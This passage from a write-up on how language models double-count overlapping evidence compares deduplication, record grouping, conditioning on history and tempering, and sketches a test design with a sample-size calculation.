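| Count all four items | 121.5 | 0.992 |
| Count each refusal once | 40.5 | 0.976 |
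| Count each document once | 13.5 | 0.931 |
| Temper everything by 0.35 | 7.0 | 0.875 |

Counting evidence once works only if it is counted in the right unit. The rota is one document but records three events, so a rule to "count each source once" would discard two of them and keep the colleague's remark, the only item that should be discarded.

Grouping is safer than deletion because it keeps all the content, but it depends on the same decision. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) held 160 words of text fixed and changed only how the text was divided into records. Splitting one source's text into four records increased its influence on four small models by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record reduced its influence by 9 to 32 points. An interview with Maria could therefore count for much more if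 it were saved as four notes instead of one file.

Headings alone barely helped the models Shao and colleagues tested, reducing error by less than 0.002 on average at every level of dependence. Haiku did slightly worse with them at a correlation of 0.3. The effect may have been larger in the medical experiment because the model had both trial labels and an instruction to combine evidence by trial.

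A program can also remove copies before the model sees them. When the program kept only one report from each group of detected copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the false claims that Metales and colleagues had inserted into real news, down from between 57% and 67%. It also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama accepted ten points fewer. A detector based on similar text found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which checked whether an article contained new names, found most of the reworded articles but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source. Colleagues' remarks about Maria are short and contain few names, so neither detector would help much, and a record of who told whom would be better.

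Conditioning on history is the only one of these methods that can count just the new information in a report that partly repeats earlier evidence. If the colleague adds that Maria refused because her daughter was ill, a model already given the rota can give weight to the reason and none to the refusal. But Murphy's results suggest keeping the history short, and a dated list of events would probably work better than full transcripts.

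Tempering doesn't require knowing where the evidence came from, but the tempering factor has to be refitted for each model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far the same evidence about scientific hypotheses moved various models. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3's odds had moved toward the truth by an average factor of about 2.7, and Claude Opus 5's by about 1.4. A tempering factor that corrects a model that updates too strongly would leave one that updates weakly barely responding to evidence.

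If no one knows how the evidence overlaps, the mild note from Shao and colleagues looks like a reasonable default. Across the four models and four levels of dependence, it never raised the error by more than 0.0002. But it did little for the models that needed correcting. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each model with and without an instruction on cases with known answers, and adopting the instruction only if it improves the Brier score enough to clearly justify the extra cost.

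### What a test on value statements would need

Some double counting can be measured without knowing what anybody values. Researchers could take a file on Maria, add a copy or paraphrase of an item already in it, and ask the model for the probability again. Any systematic change is an error, and running the unchanged file several times would show how much the answers vary by chance. The test should also include adding a new item, such as another refusal months later, because a model that ignores everything after the first page would pass a test that used only copies.

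Deciding how much weight to give partly overlapping evidence is harder. Researchers would need data on many people, a record of where each piece of evidence came from, and a separate judgement of whether the statement is true of each person. That judgement could come from an interviewer who hasn't seen the file and who talks to the person after they have had time to reflect. If the interviewer relied on the same refusals, the test would reward the models for repeating the interviewer's double counting.

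The comparison should include a direct posterior as well as the explicit methods, which should all use the same likelihood questions. Researchers should choose tempering factors on one set of people, including some with only one piece of evidence, and score them on another set.

A small hospital might not have enough nurses for this test. Suppose the correct posterior is 0.82 for every nurse, one method gives 0.82, and another counts a refusal twice and gives 0.93. The methods' Brier scores would differ by 0.11², or about 0.012, on average, but the difference for a single nurse would have a standard deviation of about 0.085, because each statement is either true or false. Detecting the average difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 380 nurses, even if every interviewer's judgement were correct.
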